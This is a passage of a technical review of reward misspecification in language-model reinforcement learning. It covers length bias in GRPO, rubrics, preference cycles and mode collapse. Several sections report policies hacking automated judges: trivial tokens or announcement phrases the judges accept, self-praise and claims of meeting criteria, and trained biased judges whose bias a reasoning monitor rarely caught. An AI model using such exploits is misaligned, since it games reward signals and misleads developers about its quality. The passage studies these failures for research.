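Suppose a group contains two correct and two wrong answers. The average reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are 1 and −1:

| Answer | Tokens | Reward | Advantage | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Long and correct | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Short and wrong | 100 | 0 | −1 | −0.01 |
| Long and wrong | 1,000 | 0 | −1 | −0.001 |

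Both wrong answers earn 0, but training discourages each token of the long one only a tenth as strongly. Long wrong answers therefore become more likely relative to short wrong ones. The division also favours short answers among the correct ones.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO, which divides every answer by the same constant instead of by its own length and drops the division by the standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with each method, using a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward levelled off, but Dr. GRPO largely prevented this. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test problems substantially shorter without reducing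 accuracy.

The reward was the same in both runs, so it can't explain the difference. The cause was a bias in the optimiser, which a per-token penalty in the reward might have hidden. Some of the growth in length remained under Dr. GRPO, which suggests that longer reasoning also helped the model find correct answers.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each of the two changes. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that dividing by the standard deviation also made answers lengthen faster. Length followed the same pattern when the researchers trained only on answers with negative advantages, but not when they trained only on answers with positive ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) likewise found that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used wrong answers as well as correct ones.

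*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones under GRPO. That pattern alone wouldn't establish a bias, because hard problems lead to both more work and more mistakes. The comparison between optimisers is better evidence.

Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older method whose published formula doesn't include it. Singhal and colleagues used one of these code libraries, so the optimiser may have contributed to the growth they measured. It can't have been the whole cause, because responses got shorter when they used the same optimiser with their balanced Stack data. Developers have since begun to remove the division, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (a 2024 survey with later updates) lists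 seven other methods that omit it.

### Charging reasoning models for length

Even with an unbiased optimiser, a verifier that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to a correct solution of 300 tokens and one of 3,000. If designers care about the difference, their reward mismeasures what they want because it leaves out part of it.

Penalizing every token, the obvious correction, can make guessing score higher than reasoning. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a 2,000-token solution is correct 60% of the time, and a 10-token guess is correct 5% of the time. With a penalty of 0.0004 per token, the solution averages 0.6 − 0.8, or −0.2, and the guess averages about 0.05. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work from 2026 in which constant length penalties made a model's reasoning collapse. Applying the length penalty only to correct answers avoids the problem in this example, because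 the solution then averages 0.6 × (1 − 0.8), or 0.12, while the guess still averages about 0.05.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows how much such choices can affect length. The researchers trained a model on mathematics with a reward from a critic, a network that scores solutions. In the critic's training data, long solutions were less often correct, so its scores favoured short ones. The researchers compared four runs with different degrees of correction for this bias. The model's responses became 35% shorter with no correction, 4% shorter and 13% longer with intermediate corrections, and 34% longer with the full correction, which also made them run into the limit on response length. Developers who apply such a correction therefore need to measure how length changes during training, because a reward that looks neutral on old responses may still make new ones longer or shorter.

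## Policies that exploit automated judges

Length is only one of the features that a language model can mistake for quality when it supplies the reward. Developers use such judges in three ways:

- Pairwise comparison: the judge reads an instruction and two responses and names the better one, as in AlpacaEval.
- Scoring against a reference: the judge reads a question, a known correct answer and a response, and decides whether the response gives the same answer. The reward is 1 for yes and 0 for no.
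- Scoring against a rubric: the judge decides which criteria a response meets, and a formula turns its verdicts into a reward.

Developers tolerate a judge's mistakes because simple programs make mistakes too. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that rule-based checkers for mathematics were almost always right when they accepted an answer but rejected about 14% of correct ones. Such a checker may reject "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours", whereas a judge will usually accept it. But a judge also reads the response as part of its input, so the response can influence the verdict in ways unrelated to the answer.

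### Answers with nothing in them

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant response to every instruction on three benchmarks judged by a version of GPT-4. A response that only praised itself won less than 1% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval. Another imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, so that the judge confused it with the material it was meant to compare. This response won 76.8% of the time after the benchmark's correction for length. An automated search for a better opening raised the rate to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model at the time. The response also scored 9.55 out of 10 on another benchmark, MT-Bench.

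Nobody trained a model in this study. People designed the response and could query the judge while they refined it, so the result doesn't show that training would lead a policy to anything similar.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed training run in which a model answered reasoning questions and a 72-billion-parameter judge compared each response with a reference answer. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It had learned to write only a phrase that announces a solution, which the judge consistently marked as correct.

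Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten trivial responses, such as a blank space or a single punctuation mark. On one set of general questions, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10%, and OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 less than 1%. But on another set, o1 accepted one of the responses 10.8% of the time.

None of this supports the expressivity explanation. The designers wanted correct answers, and any reward that encodes this goal gives no credit to an empty response. Anyone with the reference answer could easily have computed that reward. The failure is a proxy measurement error, because the judge misapplied a correct criterion.

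Some newer judges still have the weakness. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested judges on 471 mathematics problems with 14 kinds of worthless response. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted a lone symbol on 84.7% of the problems and almost nothing else. Qwen3.8-27B, released the same year and tested with the same prompt, accepted each of the 14 kinds on at most 1.5% of the problems. A developer therefore has to test the particular judge, because its age and model family are weak evidence of whether it has the weakness.

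### Which flaw a policy finds

A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge and tested it on labelled responses. It recognised 62% of correct answers, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. They then trained the same seven-billion-parameter policy with the original judge and with the fine-tuned one, using each to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. The policy exploited the fine-tuned judge but not the original. The fine-tuned judge's rewards rose above GPT-4o's verdicts on the same responses. At its best, the policy averaged 55.6% on mathematics benchmarks with the fine-tuned judge and 57.3% with the original. The labelled responses were all attempts to solve the problems, so they were a poor test of how the judge would treat responses that were not.

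A serious flaw in the judge does no harm in training if the policy never produces a response that exploits it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiplied how often the starting policy writes each kind of worthless response by how often the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per training step, a kind that the policy writes 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about six times per step. A kind that the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded only about 0.7 times per step if it makes up 0.3% of the policy's responses.

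Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy wrote such tricks only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so they first fine-tuned it on data that contained the tricks at chosen rates, then trained it against seven judges. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 runs on easy ones. In all 12 runs with exploitation, the trick with the highest product spread first, while the trick that the judge accepted most often spread first in only six. Three comparison runs without planted tricks produced no exploitation in 300 steps.

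The judges were wrong about these tricks equally often on hard and easy problems, but each mistake had more effect on the hard ones. GRPO compares a response with others to the same problem, and on a hard problem most of the others get no reward, so an accepted trick affected training about 2.6 times as strongly as on an easy one. The failure required the judge's error, but whether that error led to failure depended on the optimiser and the policy's existing habits. The experiment used a small policy and planted tricks, so it can't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

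### A missing criterion and a misapplied one

When a judge uses a rubric, a bad response can score well because the judge misapplied a criterion or because nobody wrote the criterion that would have caught the fault. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets, and the rubric has three criteria:

- +4 for explaining that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure
- +3 for suggesting another painkiller
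- +3 for naming a warning sign and saying how soon to see a doctor about it

Of the three responses, the careful one explains the risk and suggests another painkiller, but leaves out warning signs. The vague one does the same and adds "see a doctor if you feel unwell". The dangerous one meets all three criteria but also advises the user to stop taking the blood-pressure tablets for a few days. The expanded rubric in the last column deducts 8 points for unsafe advice.

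| Response | Training judge | Stronger judge, same rubric | Stronger judge, expanded rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Vague | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Dangerous | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The training judge had given the vague response credit for a warning sign and a time limit that it never stated, and the stronger judge corrects that score. The stronger judge still gives the dangerous response 1.0, as any better judge would, because that response meets every criterion. To find what the rubric omits, an investigator has to ask a doctor to rank the responses without using the rubric. If the doctor ranks the dangerous one last and can explain why, the reason becomes a new criterion.

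Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models, each from a different company, rechecked the verdicts with the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria the policy had just begun to earn credit for and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

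The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, treated something implied as stated, or accepted a response that was on the right topic but didn't make the specific claim.

To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the trained model's responses with the original model's. For the medical model trained with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's responses scored about one point higher for completeness, but nearly three points lower for concision and 0.85 points lower for accuracy. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics they analysed rewarded a response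 for containing something, and less than 9% depended on whether its claims were true or on what it left out.

The four main runs had the same settings apart from the judge, so comparing them also tests whether a better judge repairs the problem. Replacing the weaker judge with the stronger one reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. More than half of the decline therefore came from misapplied criteria. Omissions from the rubric probably caused much of the rest, but the researchers did not retrain with an expanded rubric, and they ran each setting only once.

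Judges can also give credit for a response's claims about itself. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes policies that earned rubric points by announcing that they had met the criteria. The researchers flagged such responses and had a judge regrade them, telling it to quote supporting text for each criterion about content and to ignore bare claims. Scores fell although the criteria and weights were the same, so the original judge had misapplied the rubric.

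A model is an imperfect substitute for the doctor in these tests. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), two judges who saw no rubric compared a trained science model with the original. One preferred the original in about 1% of pairs and the other in about 90%. Unlike the models that Deshpande and colleagues tested, people recognised cheating that depended on the meaning of code as well as cheating visible on its surface. Having people rescore even a small sample is therefore worthwhile when the judges disagree.

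### Judges with a planted bias

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to attribute a failure to any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced one bias at a time. They trained a four-billion-parameter model with a rubric judge and added 0.5 to the reward whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. In six of eight settings, the total reward rose while the judge's own score stalled or fell. In the other two, the policy didn't adopt the feature, perhaps because its responses so rarely contained it.

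On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. After training with a bonus for self-praise, it scored 36.1. The two training runs differed only in that bonus, so it is the best explanation for the difference of about 11 points.

Yan and Hewitt, who trained models to exceed a word limit, also trained models to be biased judges. Each model saw two answers that people had liked equally, one from a Gemini model and one from a Claude model, and divided a score of 1 between them. The correct reward was highest for an even split, while the misspecified reward was highest for giving 0.9 to the Gemini answer and was only 0.6 for an even split. After training on the misspecified reward, three models favoured the Gemini answer in 93% to 100% of cases, while models trained on the correct reward never did.

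Both rewards measure how close the scores are to a target, and they differ only in the target. Another model monitored the biased models' written reasoning but rarely detected the preference. If a developer used one of the biased models as a judge, the next policy would be rewarded for writing like Gemini. As with the word limits, the researchers chose the bias deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often developers introduce such a bias by accident.

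### How the points are added up

Correct verdicts on sensible criteria can still add up to a poor reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a four-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics, with the usual weighted sum of the criteria as its reward. Its score on detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same judge graded both. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

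The researchers could see the incentive before any training by editing the original model's answers and scoring them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing changed it.

They then grouped the criteria without rewording them, and gave points for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. The score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of it. Fine-tuning the model on example responses brought the score to 66.3, which shows that it was capable of much better.

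The weighted sum has its own expressivity gap. Suppose designers value a response only if it contains both urgent advice, worth a points, and the reason for it, worth b. A response with only one part should then score 0, the same as a response with neither, so a and b must both be 0. But then a response with both parts also scores 0, so no choice of weights works. Adding a single criterion, "gives urgent advice and the reason for it", fixes this, and the reward is still one number.

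Even without that criterion, the sum is highest for a response with both parts, so a policy that reached the optimum would do what the designers want. The missing criterion matters because training stops short of the optimum, and until then easy points count as much as essential ones. It explains only part of the failure, since grouping left most of the medical loss in place and helped little in science, where the criteria also needed rewriting.

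### What better judges and rubrics achieved

Retraining a judge can remove a known weakness. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The new judges almost never accepted the ten trivial responses, although the larger one still accepted some about 5% of the time on one set of questions. Agreement with human graders remained high. However, these tests used fixed responses, and training a policy against the judges might produce other responses that they wrongly accept.

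Judges that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning have been harder to exploit. Huang and colleagues found them much harder to fool, and a policy trained against one did not learn to exploit it. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, no policy exploited the judge of this type in any run.

Combining several judgments is less dependable. Zhao and colleagues found that taking a majority vote of a judge's verdicts didn't reliably help and could make matters worse. Voting removes random mistakes, but if a judge accepts an empty response 70% of the time, the majority will usually accept it too. An ensemble of different reward models is better because their mistakes may differ. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites work by Jacob Eisenstein and co-authors in which ensembles reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it.

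Blocking one exploit often led to another. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the trick the policy had previously learned first. The policy then learned a different trick, and exploitation began 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other. In several other runs, the policy abandoned its first trick for one that the judge accepted more often. One would expect this pattern from a judge with several separate flaws, but it does not show whether a judge without them could exist.

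Other methods change the rubric instead of the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of criteria at each training step. This makes it harder for the policy to specialise in a few criteria, but it can't add ones that are missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) attacks rubrics before training and repairs the defects it finds, which could include missing criteria.

### Qualities that no rubric lists

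Rubrics can also stop distinguishing between good responses. In one training run in *OPD Before RL*, all eight responses eventually received full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so on those prompts the rubric no longer gave the policy any reason to prefer the best response. Someone could always add another criterion, but a critic might reply that no list, however long, would capture originality or good judgement, and conclude that no reward encodes them.

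The conclusion doesn't follow, because a reward can exist without having a short description. Suppose a language has 100,000 tokens and every response is 100 tokens long, so there are 10^500 possible responses and 2^(10^500) ways to divide them into good and bad. There are at most 10^5,000 rubrics of 1,000 tokens, which is far fewer, so almost none of these divisions can be specified by a rubric of that length, even with a perfect judge. But each division has a reward that gives 1 to the good responses and 0 to the bad.

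An editor's sense of originality is not arbitrary, unlike most of these divisions, which nobody would want. If the editor can say which of two stories is more original, and the answers put the stories in a consistent order, numbers can represent that order. If a reward model learned those numbers badly, that would be measurement error.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues argue that human values are compressed into a score because of limited model capacity, pass-or-fail checks and restricted context. These are all limits on the evaluator, not on what a single number can encode.

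Two parts of the critic's objection still hold. Good judgement may be impossible to measure during training, as with career advice whose quality only becomes clear after ten years. And if originality means giving different users different plots, the trainer has to score several stories together, as with other demands for variety.

For a single story or piece of advice, the critic would need to show that the designers' own preferences have no consistent order. For example, after careful thought they might prefer story A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. An investigator can look for such cycles by asking the designers to compare the same responses on several occasions, without a rubric. If their choices show a stable order that the judge's scores contradict, the judge or its rubric is at fault.

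## Disagreement, lost variety and overconfidence

When developers pool people's votes, the group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even if no individual has circular preferences. This makes disagreement the strongest case for the expressivity explanation. Trained models also often give everyone nearly the same answer to an open question, and they often guess confidently when they should admit that they don't know. At first, these two failures also look like limits of reward.

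### Three groups and three responses

Suppose three equally large groups of people rank responses A, B and C to the same prompt from best to worst. The first group ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. The first and third groups prefer A to B, so a person chosen at random prefers A to B with probability 2/3. Likewise, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, which makes these preferences a Condorcet cycle.

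The usual training loss for reward models assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one response to another is σ of the difference between their scores. This means that the difference in scores must equal the log-odds of the vote, log[p/(1 − p)]. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show what goes wrong in the cycle. Each comparison has odds of 2 to 1, so its log-odds are ln 2, and the three add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. But for any scores,

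(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0.

So no set of scores can fit all three votes. Dropping the Bradley–Terry model doesn't help, because a reward that only had to score the winner of each vote higher would still need A above B, B above C and C above A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without ties, a reward can agree with every majority vote if and only if the votes contain no cycle.

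If designers want a reward that agrees with every majority, this is an expressivity gap, but the gap depends on the reward's inputs. Suppose the groups are children, students and specialists, and each prompt mentions the user's group. A reward that takes the prompt as input can then rank the responses differently for each group, which removes the cycle, just as recording Bob's previous action in the state removed Alice's problem.

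### When cycles become nearly certain

Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become nearly certain as the number of responses grows. They assume that at least three labellers each rank all n responses independently, following what they call a Luce model. Each response has a positive weight, and a labeller builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly picking one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight. If all the weights lie between two fixed positive bounds, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that don't depend on n.

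The simplest case, with three equally weighted labellers, shows why. Each labeller can rank three responses in six ways, which makes 216 combinations, and 12 of these produce a cycle. If all combinations are equally likely, the probability of a cycle is 1/18 for one set of three responses. But ten responses contain 120 such sets, so we should expect about seven cycles, and thirty responses contain 4,060, which gives about 226.

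These cycles come from asking so few people. Under the Luce model, a labeller drawn at random prefers response i to response j with probability w_i/(w_i + w_j), where w_i is the weight of response i. The log-odds are then log w_i − log w_j, so a reward of log w fits the preferences of the whole population exactly. If developers asked many more people about the same responses, the majority preferences would follow the order of the weights and the cycles would disappear, except among responses with equal weights, where the population has no preference to encode. Dong and colleagues describe the theorem as a result about growing pools of annotators, but it concerns a growing number of responses.

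Real populations need not follow the Luce model, and the three groups above don't. In a simulation, Liu and colleagues randomly drew the population shares of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. Adding more labellers would not remove these cycles. But people's opinions are not random draws, so we can only learn how common such cycles are by measuring them.

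### Cycles in real votes

Much of the evidence from people comes from votes in Chatbot Arena. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found some cycles among 20 models in 33,000 early conversations. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analysed 15,001 votes on 32 models and found a cyclic component larger than sampling noise would explain (p = 0.008).

Preferences have a cyclic component when the log-odds round some loop of comparisons don't add up to zero. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) points out that such preferences can still be transitive. Suppose A beats B in 52.5% of votes, A beats C in 52.5% and B beats C in 73%. The log-odds round the loop from A to B to C and back to A are 0.1 + 1 − 0.1 = 1, so no Bradley–Terry scores fit exactly. But the majorities rank the responses A, B, C, and any reward with that ranking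 agrees with every majority.

Xing suggests that such patterns can arise because voters pay more attention to some differences than to others. In the example, A might be far better than both B and C because its medical dose is correct, but few voters check doses. B might be better than C only because C is badly written, which everyone notices. If each pair receives the same number of votes, a Bradley–Terry reward model then scores B above A, because B wins 60% of its comparisons overall and A wins 52.5%. The learned reward is wrong even though the majority is right on every pair. A reward of the same form could correctly put A first, so this is a measurement error, even though no score seems to fit the votes.

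Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot in general separate how good the responses are from how much attention voters paid, so collecting more votes of the same kind won't solve this problem. Other measurements may help. In a separate dataset of perceptual judgements, response times contained information that the choices lacked about the size of a difference.

A poor fit may also have little practical effect. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry scores predict. They attribute this to voters comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. A correction with four to six extra parameters predicted new votes better but hardly changed the leaderboard's order.

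Researchers have measured cycles more often in automated judges. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two judges compare the responses that sets of three models gave to AlpacaEval instructions. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested judges on long answers to questions. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports the rate of cycles in GPT-4o's labels on Nectar, a collection of ranked responses.

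| Source | Judge | Rate of inconsistent triples |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama 4 | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 | 15.3% |
| *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* | GPT-4o | 2.0% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each comparison would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. GPT-3.5 Turbo came close to that rate. Xu and colleagues suspect that it couldn't tell the responses apart and fell back on biases, such as favoring the response in a certain position. When they averaged GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions and both orders of presentation, its preferences among 20 models contained no cycles.

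A low average rate can hide how many documents are affected, though. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), the overall rates were below 5%, but 33% to 50% of documents, depending on the judge, had at least one cycle. Cycles also seem to become less common as models improve. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured 20 models' own preferences on questions from Quora and found a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle.

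Most of this looks like judging error. Repeating the comparisons can show whether a particular cycle is stable. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) recommend separately measuring how many cycles a judge produces within one run and how much its final rankings differ between runs. They tested three models on decisions about housing and emergency care. Llama had the fewest cycles within a run, while Qwen's rankings agreed best between runs. A cycle that changes direction from run to run is noise, which averaging can remove, but a cycle that always keeps the same direction could reflect a preference that no score represents or a fixed bias in the judge.

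Some alternatives to reward models can represent cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a model that gives each response a list of numbers instead of one score and calculates the preference from both lists. For example, it could place three responses at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock on a clock face, with each beating the next one clockwise. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested such a model on cyclic data, but the researchers constructed the cycles by switching criteria between comparisons, so A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. The test shows the model can learn a cycle, but gives no evidence that people have such preferences. Deciding how much each criterion matters would also remove the cycle.

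### How much of the loss no score can remove

Dong and colleagues measure disagreement through its effect on a reward model's predictions. Before it scores a response, a reward model converts it into a list of features, called a representation, and two responses with the same features must receive the same score. The researchers compare the reward model's prediction loss with that of an ideal predictor that knows the true share of votes for every pair. They prove that the excess is the sum of two parts:

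- Embedding loss, which comes from information that the representation discards.
- Agreement cost, which arises because no scores fit the votes that remain visible.

The cycle of three shows how embedding loss and agreement cost are related. Suppose the representation has one feature, which A and C share and B lacks. B loses to A two-thirds of the time and beats C two-thirds of the time, so it wins half its votes against the two together, and equal scores fit that result exactly. The excess loss is about 0.057 per comparison, on top of an unavoidable 0.637, and all of it is embedding loss. If a second feature separates A from C, the representation discards no information, but equal scores are still the best available. The excess is still 0.057, but all of it is now agreement cost.

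Dong and colleagues calculated both parts for three real datasets, in which people rated jokes (Jester), ranked types of sushi (Sushi) and compared chatbot conversations (MT-Bench). As the representation became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

The limits of a single score can't alone explain that low point. If a richer representation keeps every distinction that the simpler one made, as their theory assumes, a reward model can ignore the new features and do as well as before. Any rise in the total must therefore have another cause, such as how the researchers fitted the rewards. The agreement cost also measures departures from the Bradley–Terry model, so it can be positive even when the majorities contain no cycle. The results suggest that a single set of scores fits pooled opinions about jokes,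 sushi and conversations imperfectly, but they don't show that the misfit made any trained model behave badly.

### Votes that leave out the reasons

A vote records which response someone preferred, but not why or how strongly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) uses the term "hidden context" for facts that affect people's preferences but are missing from the reward model's input, such as who is voting or which criterion they have in mind.

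For example, suppose a blunt reply slightly helps 60% of the people who send a certain prompt, by 1 point each, and badly hurts the other 40%, by 10 points each. A gentle reply has no effect on anyone. The blunt reply wins 60% of the votes, so the reward model scores it higher, even though it does 3.4 points of harm on average. A reward could express the average benefit, since that is a single number for each reply. This is a measurement error, because the votes didn't record how strong people's preferences were.

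Siththaranjan and co-authors show that ordinary reward learning in effect ranks responses by how often they win against all the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. They propose predicting a range of scores for each response, so that developers can detect hidden context when the range is wide. Using the range cautiously reduced vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

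The Borda count can disagree with the majority even when majority preferences contain no cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two labellers rank three responses A, B, C and three labellers rank them C, A, B. C beats each of the others by three votes to two. But A beats B by five votes to none, so A wins more votes overall, seven to C's six, and receives the highest learned reward. A single score could also rank C first, so the disagreement doesn't come from limiting the reward to one score.

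C isn't obviously the better choice, either. Everyone ranks A first or second, while two of the five rank C last, so designers who want an answer that nobody strongly dislikes might well choose A. A reward that doesn't reproduce a majority vote may therefore still encode what the designers want.

### What designers want when people disagree

In the original cycle, whichever response the model gives, two-thirds of people prefer some other one. The model therefore can't follow an instruction to give the response that a majority prefers to every alternative, because no such response exists. The designers have to say how they want to settle such disagreements before anyone can ask whether a reward encodes the objective.

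If they consider all three responses acceptable, giving each the same reward expresses that. If they want the greatest average benefit, the reward for each response is its average benefit.

Developers may instead want to protect whichever group does worst. Suppose each group gains 2 points from its first choice, 1 from its second and 0 from its third. A model that always gives the same response leaves one group with 0, while a model that gives each response a third of the time gives every group an average of 1. As with other worst-case rules, no Markov reward ranks all policies by the worst-off group's result. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty and co-authors, 2024) therefore learns a separate reward for each group and trains the policy to raise the worst-off group's result. It reports that this improved win rates for minority groups by over 33% without making the majority worse off.

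A single reward can often produce the same final model. If the objective is the lowest group reward minus a KL penalty, the minimax theorem implies that some fixed weighting of the groups' rewards has the same optimal policy. As with the limit on breaches, the weights can be found during training, here by favouring whichever group is currently doing worst. The weighted reward still ranks other policies differently than the original objective does.

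Another way to settle disagreements is Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and co-authors, many of them at Google DeepMind, proposed in 2023. It works in two steps:

1. Developers train a preference model that reads two responses and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first.
2. They look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, by treating training as a game between two copies of the language model.

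In the cycle, a policy that always gives A loses to C two-thirds of the time. A policy that gives each response a third of the time wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent, since (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2. Nash learning changes the form of the objective because it makes the value of a response depend on what the opponent does, which a fixed score for each response can't reproduce.

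Liu and colleagues argue that Nash learning protects minority preferences. They prove that, without ties, the Nash policy varies its responses exactly when no single response beats all the others. But when there are only two responses, one always beats the other. If 51% of people prefer one and 49% prefer the other, the Nash policy gives the majority's choice every time, as ordinary RLHF would without a KL penalty. Nash learning therefore protects the minority only when majority preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

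Even a cycle may not affect the best policy. In another of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of the votes. Nash learning always gives the fourth response, and so does a policy trained on any reward that ranks it first. The reward fails to reproduce only the preferences among the other three responses, which the model should never give.

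*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers a way to find the consistent orderings that could produce a cycle when combined. It assumes that each of the language models' own choices comes from one of several such orderings, and recovers them from the pooled choices. If the same method worked on human votes, designers could see which groups disagree and decide how to treat them. To blame a failure on the cycle itself, an investigator would have to show that the cycle persists with many voters, that no suitable reward exists for any acceptable way of resolving it, and that it affects what the trained model does.

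### Answers that become too alike

A model asked many times for a joke about coffee may tell almost the same joke each time. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse, and two 2025 papers explain it differently.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, by Anthony GX-Chen and co-authors, attributes lost variety to the training objective. Suppose three jokes are equally good, and the reference model tells them 90%, 9% and 1% of the time. If the jokes earn the same reward, the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps them in the proportion 90:9:1, however strong the penalty is. If their rewards differ, a weak penalty magnifies the effect of the difference. A perfect optimiser would then produce a model with little variety, because the optimal policy itself has little variety.

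GX-Chen and co-authors correct this by giving extra reward to good answers that the reference model rarely gives, much as extra reward for tails evened out the coin. They tested the method on language models and on models that generate chemical structures, and reported that both quality and variety improved.

The correction changes only the rewards, although the paper's title attributes the problem to the objective. The original rewards reflected that the jokes were equally good but not that the designers wanted to hear all of them, which is proxy measurement error. Recipes that drop the KL penalty are different because, without it, no reward for individual responses can make a varied policy the only optimum.

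*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and co-authors, 2025) attributes the loss of variety to raters' tendency to prefer familiar text. The paper models the learned reward as true quality plus α times the log of the response's probability under the base model. The researchers tested whether raters found the more probable response more helpful, using 6,874 pairs from a public dataset that raters had judged equally correct. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, so raters tended to favour typical text.

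Leaving aside the effect of true quality, this bias raises each of the reference model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β under a KL penalty. If α and β are both 0.1, the power is 2, and the three equally good jokes that started at 90%, 9% and 1% end up at about 99%, 1% and 0.01%.

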